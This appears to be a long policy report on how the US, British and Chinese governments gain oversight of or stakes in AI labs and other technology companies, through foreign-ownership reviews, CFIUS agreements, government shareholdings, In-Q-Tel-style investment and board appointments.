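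Anthropic's Top Secret clearance shows that DCSA was satisfied about foreign ownership when it granted the clearance. The agency may have found no FOCI, or found some and accepted a remedy for it. Since then, Anthropic has had to report any material change.

xAI's position changed when SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026. xAI had earlier raised money from Gulf investors, including Qatar's sovereign fund, whose stakes the merger would have diluted. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's share of the votes after its stock market listing at about 82.4%. Musk, a US citizen, could then elect the whole board, so a foreign shareholder could not do so against his wishes. DCSA would still look at contracts, debts and any promised seats.

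Less is public about OpenAI's shareholders. Its best-known foreign investor is SoftBank, a Japanese company that has invested tens of billions of dollars and probably owns well over 5%. If so, any OpenAI company with a clearance would have to disclose SoftBank's stake and the owners behind it. The likely remedy would depend on whether SoftBank had a right to a board seat. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft registration for a stock listing, but the public can't see such a draft to find out who owns the company.

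Even public filings may reveal little about security agreements. Verstein found that affected companies gave investors very few details, with some exceptions. The surveillance company Verint disclosed that it operated under a proxy agreement, and Allison Transmission, which makes vehicle parts, warned investors that an outside director would be hard to remove. A lab that had to accept such a director might have to issue a similar warning.

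### Extending the checks to unclassified contracts

FOCI checks have historically applied to companies doing classified work, as Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) explains. On 7 May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending them to unclassified contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, implements section 847 of a 2020 defence law.

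A company bidding for such a contract would send DCSA its Form 328 and contact details for its foreign beneficial owners, meaning those who ultimately benefit from the shares. The Pentagon office buying the product would decide, with DCSA's advice, whether the ownership posed a risk. If the risk was manageable, the company would have to agree to the office's remedy when the contract was awarded and carry it out within 90 days. Contracting officers would also check a company's status before changing or extending a contract. Squire Patton Boggs noted that ownership would in effect become a condition of keeping the work as well as winning it.

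A contractor that thought a change had put it under FOCI would have three business days to report the new owner. If DCSA then told the contractor that the ownership posed a risk, the contractor would have ten business days to start carrying out the agency's recommendations.

For companies without a clearance, the proposed definition of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) covers foreign power over a company that might endanger national security or "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or that could harm performance of the contract. It can apply even when no classified information is involved. An official could apply this definition to a lab's model weights more easily than the existing test, which is mainly about government secrets.

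It is less clear how many AI contracts the rule would reach. It would exempt commercial products and services unless a senior Pentagon official decides that a contract involves a national security risk. The department had not yet chosen that official when it published the proposal. An ordinary chatbot subscription would probably be exempt by default, but a model with access to sensitive military data might not be. OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command would fall below the threshold. The labs' 2025 prototype agreements, which are among the Pentagon's best-known AI deals, have much higher ceilings. But they are "other transaction" agreements, and the proposal might not cover them because it amends the rules for ordinary defence contracts.

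The Pentagon estimated that the proposed rule could affect 37,740 companies, about three times the number of cleared facilities that DCSA already struggles to inspect. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) warned of delays to purchases and company deals. CODSIA (2026), a coalition of defence industry associations, supported the rule's security aims in its comments on 6 July, the day the consultation closed. The Pentagon had received 36 comments by mid-July, when the rule was still a proposal.

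## National security agreements from investment and telecoms reviews

A lab that does no classified work doesn't deal with DCSA, but it may still have to negotiate with the government when it raises money from foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risk, whether or not the American company has a clearance. If it finds a risk, it can demand a national security agreement, a binding contract that may last for years after the deal closes.

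### When CFIUS can review a stake in a lab

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses it. The rights attached to a stake matter more than its size. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can terminate the company's significant contracts, and so does one with 9% that can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not have control.

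Since 2020 CFIUS has also been able to review some non-controlling stakes in "TID" businesses, which deal in critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to the text on FindLaw, such a stake counts if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in the company's substantive decisions.

It is unclear whether a frontier lab deals in critical technology, because the definition depends on export controls. A Biden administration rule would have put the first export controls on model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, according to the law firm Steptoe. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline (Fortune, 2026). Such an order would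 make a model a critical technology only if it also placed the model in one of the export-control categories that CFIUS uses, which a restriction addressed to one company might not do.

A company can qualify more easily through personal data, by holding certain sensitive data on more than a million people. FindLaw gives the example of a credit-reporting agency. The categories include information about physical and mental health, which people often type into chatbots, so a lab with a popular consumer product would probably qualify even if its model weights alone would not make it do so.

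CFIUS probably could not review the Gulf sovereign fund's investment in the earlier example if the fund held 8% of a lab and had no special rights. If the fund held 15% and had a board seat, CFIUS could review the investment provided the lab was a TID business. The fund could also invest through an American-managed venture fund. eCFR gives an example in which a foreign partner in such a fund gets no technical information, board rights or say in the company, so the rules don't cover its investment.

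### When filing is compulsory

Most companies choose whether to notify CFIUS. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing at least 30 days before completion in two situations:

- **Government money:** a foreign state has a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business. In general, the state must hold at least 49% of the investor, and the investor must acquire at least 25% of the votes in the business.
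- **Controlled technology:** the company makes or develops a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor.

The Gulf fund's 15% stake would not meet the first test, so a filing would be mandatory only if export controls covered something the lab develops. Investments held through a cleared company are exempt from the second test if the company operates under a security control, special security, proxy or voting trust agreement, because DCSA or another agency already supervises it.

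Skipping a voluntary filing is risky because CFIUS can open a review itself, even after the deal has closed. Its annual report for 2025 (CFIUS) records thousands of possible unreported deals. Officials investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. A lab and its investors also have a good reason to file because a deal that CFIUS has cleared gets a "safe harbor" from further review, with limited exceptions.

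### From a review to an agreement

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, and CFIUS can add a 45-day investigation. If no agreement would resolve the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order the investor to sell.

Companies can get more time than these deadlines allow by withdrawing a notice and filing it again. They withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. They usually withdrew because officials had identified a risk and the companies wanted more time to consider the proposed terms. In seven cases, the companies abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or because they would not accept the ones it proposed.

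An agreement is voluntary in that the parties can abandon the deal, but a lab that needs the money to pay for computing may have little choice. Most deals don't require an agreement. CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, and only 15 notices, about 7%, after negotiating an agreement.

### What the agreements require

CFIUS doesn't publish the agreements, but its report lists the kinds of terms it used in 2025. Several would matter a good deal to a lab:

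| Term | Possible effect on a lab |
|---|---|
| A security officer, director or board observer approved by the government | Officials have a contact who knows the lab's plans |
| Limits on who can reach certain technology or systems | The lab must document who can open the weights |
| Government non-objection before data moves to a new location | Officials learn where the lab keeps the data and can object to a move |
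| Only authorised vendors for certain products | Officials can rule out a cloud or equipment supplier |
| Outside monitors and independent audits | Another organisation examines the lab's security |
| Continued supply to the government for a set period | The lab can't simply withdraw its model from an agency |

A term requiring a company to keep supplying the government gives officials the most leverage. It exists to stop a foreign owner from cutting off a product that an agency relies on, but it would also bind a lab that wanted to stop serving the military because of how the military used its model. CFIUS also lists terms that require meetings about business plans that could affect government supply, and terms that give the government rights if a company leaves a line of business.

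SoftBank's 2013 purchase of control of the phone company Sprint is an older example of a vendor veto. The companies disclosed that the government would approve a security director on Sprint's board and could review certain suppliers of network equipment. They also agreed to remove some existing equipment from the network of Sprint's affiliate Clearwire. SoftBank is now one of OpenAI's largest investors.

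Agencies monitor compliance through regular reports, requests for information and site visits. During visits, they interview executives and ordinary staff, check records and systems, and test physical and "logical" access controls (software rules on who can open a file). If an agreement covered a lab's weights, an inspector could learn how the lab protects them. None of the listed terms gives the government a copy of a company's software or administrator control of its machines, though an individual agreement could go further.

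### How long agreements last

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. That year it ended 23 and materially changed four. At that pace, ending all 234 would take about ten years. The law requires CFIUS to review periodically whether each agreement is still necessary, and an agreement may also end when the foreign investor sells its stake.

Agencies made only 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements, down from 79 the year before, according to the law firm Wiley Rein. Gaps in government funding disrupted CFIUS's work for much of 2025, which may explain some of the fall.

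### Penalties, and the T-Mobile case

T-Mobile US, a phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS said the delay hampered its efforts to investigate. T-Mobile paid a $60 million penalty, which the government announced in August 2024. The company blamed technical problems during the merger and said the data had stayed within the law enforcement community.

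CFIUS punished T-Mobile partly for telling officials too late, so a lab under a similar agreement would have good reason to report a suspected leak of model weights before it knew what had happened. A fine like T-Mobile's would hardly trouble a company with Anthropic's revenue. But a rule that took effect in December 2024 raised the maximum penalty for breaching a newer agreement to the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal and the value of the offender's interest in the business.

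CFIUS can also reopen a cleared deal after a material breach, and the president could then order the investor to sell. CFIUS says that many breaches bring no penalty. Its 2025 report mentions two formal findings against companies, both for failing to make a mandatory filing.

### Team Telecom

Companies need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to land an undersea cable in the United States or to carry international calls and data as a telecoms operator. The FCC normally refers applications from companies with significant foreign ownership to a group of agencies known as Team Telecom. The Justice Department chairs the group, and the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security are the other members. An initial review can take 120 days, and a second can take 90 more. The group can recommend that the FCC refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the company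 keeps to a national security agreement.

Training or selling a model doesn't require one of these licences. A lab could come under review if it or its parent company owned a cable, as some parents do. In 2021 Google and Meta signed agreements covering a Pacific cable originally meant to reach Hong Kong. They promised to assess the risk to sensitive data every year and to be able to stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, relies on FCC licences for its Starlink satellites, so a licence application that raised questions about foreign ownership could lead to a similar review of its owners.

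Team Telecom agreements are often public because they become part of the FCC's licensing records. The cable agreements concern communications traffic and the equipment that carries it, so officials would learn little from them about Gemini or any other model.

CFIUS reviews data centres more often than Team Telecom does. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check whether a site is close to a listed military installation or inside a covered port, and whether it serves a cable landing point. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) summarises a law firm's analysis that foreign funding can also lead to a review, particularly for a site with advanced computing equipment. If a lab rents such a site, officials might have the right to inspect the building where its weights are stored, under an agreement that only the landlord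 signed.

### TikTok and Oracle

TikTok is the closest precedent for outside inspection of an AI company's technology. Its recommendation algorithm, the app's most valuable asset, is a trained system, like a language model. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, negotiated with CFIUS for years over a plan called Project Texas, which the government never signed. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell or close the American business, and a joint venture took it over in January 2026.

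| Matter | Project Texas, as proposed | Joint venture, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance, with an independent board for the US unit | Mostly new investors; Oracle has 15% and ByteDance 19.9% |
| Algorithm | Runs in Oracle's cloud | ByteDance licenses it; the venture retrains it on US data in Oracle's cloud |
| Source code | Oracle inspects all of it, then builds and releases the app | The venture reviews it, "assisted" by Oracle |
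| US officials | Could examine the code and, for some breaches, suspend the service | No right of inspection announced |

The first column draws on Fortune (2026), TikTok's court filings and its 2024 testimony to Maryland legislators. The second draws mainly on the venture's announcement, republished by its investor Silver Lake.

The deal proposed in September 2025 already included the licensed algorithm. A spokesperson for the House committee on China objected at the time that there "can't be any shared algorithm with ByteDance" (Fortune (2025)), but the licence went ahead.

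TikTok put parts of Project Texas into practice without a signed agreement. TikTok (2025) wrote that Oracle and independent inspectors could see its full source code, including the recommendation algorithms, at "transparency centers". TikTok was fighting a ban and had a strong incentive to stress its openness, but the arrangement suggests that a technology company will open its most valuable code to outsiders if it would otherwise lose the American market.

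It is much less certain that inspection works. The Justice Department told a court that the code contained 2 billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked Oracle in a letter whether reviewers would notice malicious code hidden in an urgent security patch. He pointed out in a second letter, to the joint venture, that a more thorough review means slower updates.

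Reading the code would reveal even less about a frontier model. Inspectors could check the training software and the controls on the model's weights, but most of what the model has learned is in the weights, which nobody can read like code. Inspectors would also have to test the model's behaviour, and they might still miss a well-hidden fault.

Four months after the deal closed, Markey could not find out whether Oracle's employees would read any source code. Oracle had refused to give details when his staff asked. Oracle also has a conflict of interest because it partly owns the business whose security it helps to check. CFIUS's usual terms require monitors to avoid or disclose such conflicts.

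Oracle, rather than the government, holds TikTok's algorithm. But Oracle is one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements, and officials who wanted something from TikTok could pressure Oracle instead.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States, so this deal needed a different arrangement. The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed with the American and Emirati governments. G42 promised to follow American rules on trade and security, and had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

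Despite its name, the agreement relies heavily on Microsoft to make G42 comply. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could enforce G42's promises through arbitration in London. He also discussed keeping chips and model weights in a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with its own entry controls. The companies haven't published the agreement's full text, so outsiders can't tell what reports or inspection rights the American government receives.

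Other labs may depend on these safeguards too. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using chips in the Emirates to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If copies of those models run there, their protection depends partly on promises among Microsoft, G42 and two governments.

### Whether any frontier lab has an agreement

There is no public record of a CFIUS agreement that covers a frontier lab's models or weights. The cable agreements bind Google and Meta, which develop such models, but for reasons unrelated to the models.

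The lack of a public record is weak evidence that no agreement exists, because the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. Investors from the countries that fund American labs file often. From 2023 to 2025, the United Arab Emirates accounted for 61 notices, second only to China's 87, and Singapore accounted for 43. But CFIUS clears most deals without an agreement, and a lab can keep a foreign stake outside the rules by giving the investor no board seat, technical information or say in its decisions. A small stake in a large funding round may well meet those conditions.

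### Faster reviews for known investors

President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 called for faster treatment of investors from allied countries. CFIUS began a Known Investor pilot that May with a sample of frequent filers. These investors answer a longer questionnaire than the ordinary rules require, before they have a deal to report. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a permanent programme. The proposed conditions include a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

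The programme doesn't change the legal process or which deals CFIUS can review. If it works, a sovereign fund that has already answered the questions could invest in a lab with less delay. Officials would also know more about the fund, but not necessarily about the lab.

The same policy aims to end open-ended agreements for investments from adversary countries. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* notes that the share of notices cleared with an agreement fell from about 15% in 2023 to 8% in 2024, before the policy existed. In future, a lab might get a list of tasks with an end date, which would give officials fewer years to ask questions.

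### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Britain's law, in force since January 2022, applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. The original definition of the AI field covers AI used for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. A general-purpose model might do all of these, but it isn't clear that every lab developing one would be covered. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definition.

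Ministers can also "call in" deals that nobody had to report, including smaller stakes that bring material influence, and can generally do so for up to five years. Unlike CFIUS, they can review the purchase or licensing of an asset even if nobody buys a stake in its owner. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. On the same reasoning, they could probably review a British lab's decision to license its model weights.

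Ministers have broad powers to order a person to supply information or attend to give evidence, as long as the demand is proportionate and helps them carry out their functions under the Act. They can use these powers while still deciding whether to call in a deal. A lab might have to explain what its model can do and who can access the weights. A demand for the weights would be hard to justify if a written answer or a supervised test would be enough.

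If ministers find a risk, they can block the deal or impose conditions, which may include appointing someone to supervise the company's activities. Breaking an order is a crime, and a company can be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain is more open than the United States about the result. The British government must publish a notice of each final order, so the public would normally learn that a British lab was under one, though the notice can leave out sensitive details.

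## Government shareholdings and state venture capital

A government can hold shares in companies itself, as well as set conditions on other investors' shares through investment reviews. By mid-2026 the Trump administration had announced 30 deals, worth $26.7 billion, in which it took direct ownership or something close to it, according to *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

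### The rights that come with a stake

An ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on profits, and the two sides can negotiate almost anything else. Parsont (2026), in *USG Equity in the Critical Minerals Sector*, a law firm's presentation on recent federal deals, listed the rights that agencies can get:

- information about the company and a right to inspect it
- one or two seats on the board, or an observer who attends meetings
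- votes alongside the ordinary shareholders
- vetoes over mergers, stock market listings, changes to the charter, new shares and large debts

A veto over borrowing would give officials a lot of leverage over a lab that borrows to build data centres. Information and inspection rights would give them insight into its finances and plans. Owning shares, even a majority, would not automatically entitle the state to take custody of the model weights, because shareholders own part of a company but have no personal claim on its property.

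Parsont describes "springing" rights, which take effect only when something goes wrong and can let an investor elect most of the board if the company breaks its agreement. A government with such rights and 5% of a lab could therefore take control if the lab missed an obligation, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of the government's power.

### Intel: a large stake with few rights

The Commerce Department got its Intel shares in August 2025 without spending new money. It agreed to pay out $8.87 billion in grants that the chipmaker had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing. Intel (2025) put the average price at $20.47 a share and the stake at 9.9%.

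About 37% of the shares went into escrow, to be released as the government makes payments under a Pentagon chip programme. The government still gets half of the shares tied to any payment it never makes.

The Commerce Department has no board seat or information rights at Intel, and it must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely on proposals that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. At an AI lab, the last exception could let a government with these terms vote its whole stake against a shareholder proposal to stop selling to the military.

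The agreement also discourages Intel from selling its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, though it gives the government no formal veto over a sale. The Commerce Department holds warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of that business falls below 51%. In July 2026 the government's stake was worth $42 billion, which implies a share price of about $97. At that price, if Intel's ownership had fallen below 51%, the government could have bought shares worth about $23 billion for $4.8 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

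### MP Materials and U.S. Steel: more power for less money

In July 2025 the Pentagon invested $400 million, less than a twentieth of the Intel sum, in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. It received preferred stock that it can convert into ordinary shares, and a ten-year warrant to buy more at $30.03 each. Together these represented 15% of the company.

According to Mason, Sainz and colleagues in *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, MP Materials needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to its board and to make certain deals involving shares or assets. It also had to end its share buybacks and its sales to some foreign partners. The Pentagon guaranteed a minimum price for some of MP's products for ten years and committed to ensuring that a new factory could sell all its magnets. The company's plans depend on these commitments, so they probably give the Pentagon more leverage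 than its shares do.

The government holds a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which it received in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion. The share pays no dividends and carries no general vote. But according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), it lets the government appoint one director and block many decisions, including cutting promised investment, moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad and buying competitors.

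S&P Global (2025) reported that the terms bar Nippon from closing, idling or selling one Illinois plant before June 2027, or any other U.S. Steel site before June 2035, with exceptions such as temporary shutdowns.

| Company | What the government gave | Stake | Votes and board | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.87 billion in grants already awarded | 9.9%, plus conditional warrants | Votes with the board, with three exceptions; no seat | None, though the warrants penalise a sale of the foundry business |
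| MP Materials | $400 million, plus a loan and purchase guarantees | 15% if it converts its stock and uses its warrant | Restrictions on foreign directors | Foreign board nominees; certain share and asset deals |
| U.S. Steel | Approval of the takeover | One share | One director; no general vote | Plant closures, relocation, investment cuts and others |

If a foreign investor held the golden share, CFIUS would probably treat it as control.

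The share's powers are also unusually personal. According to the Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), US Steel's charter requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president.

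In a letter of November 2025, Trump (2025) gave the consent rights to a Commerce official and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, to the board. The appointments last as long as the two remain government employees. The companies had described the board seat as "independent", but Shapiro works for the government, unlike the outside directors of foreign-owned cleared companies. If a lab had a director like Shapiro, a serving official would receive board papers about its next model.

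### The pressure on Intel's board

Shapiro also seems to have helped arrange the Intel stake, since a Commerce lawyer of the same name appears in papers from a shareholder lawsuit. *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's report on the papers. On a call in August 2025, Shapiro told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to the company's notes. A summary for the directors recorded that Intel could refuse, but that refusing would have consequences Shapiro could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

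Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors approved a deal two days later.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026 and alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal judge was due to hear the case on 10 December. The notes suggest that the government had leverage over Intel before it owned any shares, because officials controlled billions of dollars that Intel was counting on. The company gave up the stake to get that money.

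### Deals since Intel

The Commerce Department has continued to ask for equity in return for grants. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven chip technology companies a combined $874 million, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries. The department said it would receive a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). That wording rules out a majority but not a board seat or a veto. The department also announced nine quantum computing deals in one week, which Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, called closer to term sheets than signed agreements.

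Other deals include options that could make the government's stake much larger. The Pentagon can buy another 3.75% of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, for one cent a share. According to CFR's *How the Government Invests*, the government can force the nuclear company Westinghouse to list on the stock market if its value passes $30 billion, and has a five-year option to buy 20% of it at a steep discount.

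The Commerce Department also asked for a controlling 51% stake in Pure Lithium, a battery startup, according to Bolt (2026), in *The Commerce Department Asked for a 51 Percent Controlling Stake*. The startup refused. DeHaven (2026), in *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, noted that refusing is harder when a company needs a federal permit or is waiting for money the government has promised. A frontier lab may need permits for its data centres and permission to export its models.

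Outsiders may never see the terms of some of these deals. Roytburg found no central record of the government's holdings, and private companies don't have to publish securities filings. If the government bought a stake in a private lab, the public might know the size of the stake but not what veto rights came with it.

### In-Q-Tel

Intelligence agencies have used a gentler form of investment since 1999, when the CIA helped set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm. Its main purpose is to find technology that the agencies can use, and any profit is secondary. A typical investment has four steps:

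1. Agency staff describe their problems, and an office inside the CIA turns these into an unclassified list that In-Q-Tel can discuss with companies.
2. In-Q-Tel looks for startups whose products might help and examines their technology and finances.
3. It buys shares or warrants, usually alongside private investors, and signs a contract for a work programme. The contract pays the startup to adapt its product to the agencies' needs.
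4. The agencies test the result and can buy it under a separate contract.

The work programme usually matters more to the agencies than the shares. It gives them a reason to see prototypes, ask for features and talk to engineers long before the product is ready. In-Q-Tel often has an observer on the startup's board, so it can follow the company's plans. Palantir took In-Q-Tel's money in its early years and developed its software with feedback from intelligence analysts. It later helped bring Claude onto classified networks.

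A startup that trains models might give In-Q-Tel test results, technical plans and access to an early version. A work programme could also require the startup to deliver a model adapted for an agency, and if the agency ran that model on its own machines, it would hold the weights. Buying shares doesn't require such a delivery, so whether the startup had to deliver a model would depend on the contract.

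Outside reviews of In-Q-Tel have been more favourable about the idea than about how it works. In 2001 a panel organised by Business Executives for National Security, a non-profit group, concluded that the model made sense and that the CIA should continue it. The panel thought the CIA's main difficulty was getting new products into everyday use once In-Q-Tel had found them. In 2016 the Wall Street Journal found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded. It also reported that In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret.

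In-Q-Tel has usually invested between $500,000 and $3 million at a time. That can be important to a new company, but $3 million would have been 0.01% of Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. A lab of that size doesn't need the money, though it may buy software from startups that do.

### The Office of Strategic Capital and Britain's fund

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital mostly lends money. A 2025 law gave it funds to support up to $200 billion in loans and guarantees for 33 kinds of technology. Mason and colleagues' list of these includes microelectronics, edge computing and cybersecurity but doesn't name AI, so the office is probably more relevant to the labs' suppliers. The office lent MP Materials $150 million for 12 years at one percentage point above the yield on ten-year government bonds.

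Under its first lending programme, the office reviewed borrowers' foreign ownership and could not finance technology solely for defence. The lender can see the borrower's finances and set conditions while the debt lasts, although a loan gives officials no vote.

Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund, set up in 2018 with the state-owned British Business Bank, is closer to In-Q-Tel. It supports technologies with commercial and security uses, and aims to help the national security agencies find and adopt them. It invests directly in companies and through private venture funds. In the second case, the fund's managers deal with the startup, so officials are likely to learn less about the startup.

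### China's 1% stakes

China has shown that a government can get a lot from a very small stake. State investors take "special management shares", as Chinese officials call them, which are typically 1% of the subsidiary that holds a technology company's Chinese licences. The foreign-listed parent doesn't have to sell them any of its own shares.

In 2020, an entity linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. Weibo's annual reports disclose that the investor can appoint a director and veto certain content decisions. The following year, a similar entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats with Wu Shugang, an official from the regulator.

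Evidence about what these directors do comes mostly from documents that list their powers. The Financial Times reported that the ByteDance director had authority over content and a say in business strategy and senior appointments. TikTok has said that the stake exists to meet Chinese licensing rules and doesn't affect its business outside China. No public board minutes show how often a director has used a veto, or whether one has asked for an algorithm or a model's weights.

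A director from the regulator may rarely need to vote, because managers know that the regulator can suspend their apps and a quiet objection in a meeting could be enough. The seat would still let officials hear about a product before its launch and object early. ByteDance now also develops leading Chinese language models, so a seat justified by news and video could give the regulator some insight into its AI work.

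### Whether any government owns part of a frontier lab

By early December 2026, the US government was not publicly known to have bought shares in a leading American AI lab, but it had discussed doing so. On 5 June Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The next day, Chen (2026) wrote in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the administration was reportedly talking to OpenAI but had not settled any details.

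OpenAI seems to have been willing to give the government equity. Tech Times described a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which it would donate shares. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity. Tech Times reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the equity.

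*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. A 5% stake would therefore be worth $42.5 billion, about as much as the whole Intel holding was worth in July. Stan found that there was no legal mechanism for the plan. Commerce could use CHIPS Act grants to get its Intel shares, but it would need another legal basis to take a stake in a lab without such grants. The reports give the size of the proposed stake but don't mention votes, information rights or vetoes, which would determine how much influence and access officials gained.

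Foreign sovereign funds hold stakes in American labs, and some other governments already own shares in AI developers in their own countries. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has invested in Mistral, the leading French lab. In March 2025 companies owned by the Chinese cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Zhipu, which develops large language models. Both labs are behind the American leaders, so whether they count as frontier labs depends on how broadly the term is defined.

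### Whether the public should own shares in labs

The simplest argument for public ownership is that taxpayers should share in the profits. Trump told reporters that a stake in AI companies could make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *It would make 'em rich*). The government's Intel shares rose in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion in less than a year, a gain that a grant would not have produced. But the government gets that money only if it sells, and federal budget documents don't record the gain. In August 2026, market strategists told Fortune (2026) that scrutiny from Congress and the courts could threaten the value of the government's stakes. A tax on AI profits could raise money without making the government a shareholder.

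Another argument for government ownership is that it would help officials oversee a dangerous technology. With a stake like the one in Intel, officials would learn almost nothing beyond what any shareholder can read. They could learn about risks before a model's release if the shares came with a board seat or inspection right. Congress could instead require every lab to report those risks, including labs that refused to give up any shares.

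The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Abdullahi (2026) raised this problem about the OpenAI proposal in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose more than $4 billion. If Anthropic gave no shares, officials would also have a financial reason to favour OpenAI when awarding contracts. Altman's idea that all leading labs contribute would reduce the incentive to favour OpenAI but worsen the conflict between profiting from the labs and regulating them.

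Officials can also have personal financial conflicts of interest. Roytburg reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government took its stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust.

Shares could also make informal pressure easier. An official who calls a lab about its usage policy can present the request as a major investor's concern, and the lab's managers can't easily separate that concern from the government's power over their contracts and permits. Intel warned its shareholders that the government's interests might differ from theirs, and that having the government as a major shareholder could hurt its business abroad, which brought in 76% of its revenue. A lab could have the same problem, especially if foreign customers feared that a government shareholder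 might get access to their conversations.

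## Former intelligence and defence officials at AI labs

Several AI labs have hired former intelligence and defence officials as directors, advisers or managers. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command until that February, to its board. Critics suspect that such people give intelligence agencies informal access to the labs, which would not require the government to own shares.

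### Who serves at which lab

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Nakasone as an independent director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Nakasone belongs to the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can require fixes to a model or delay its release, according to Inside Philanthropy.

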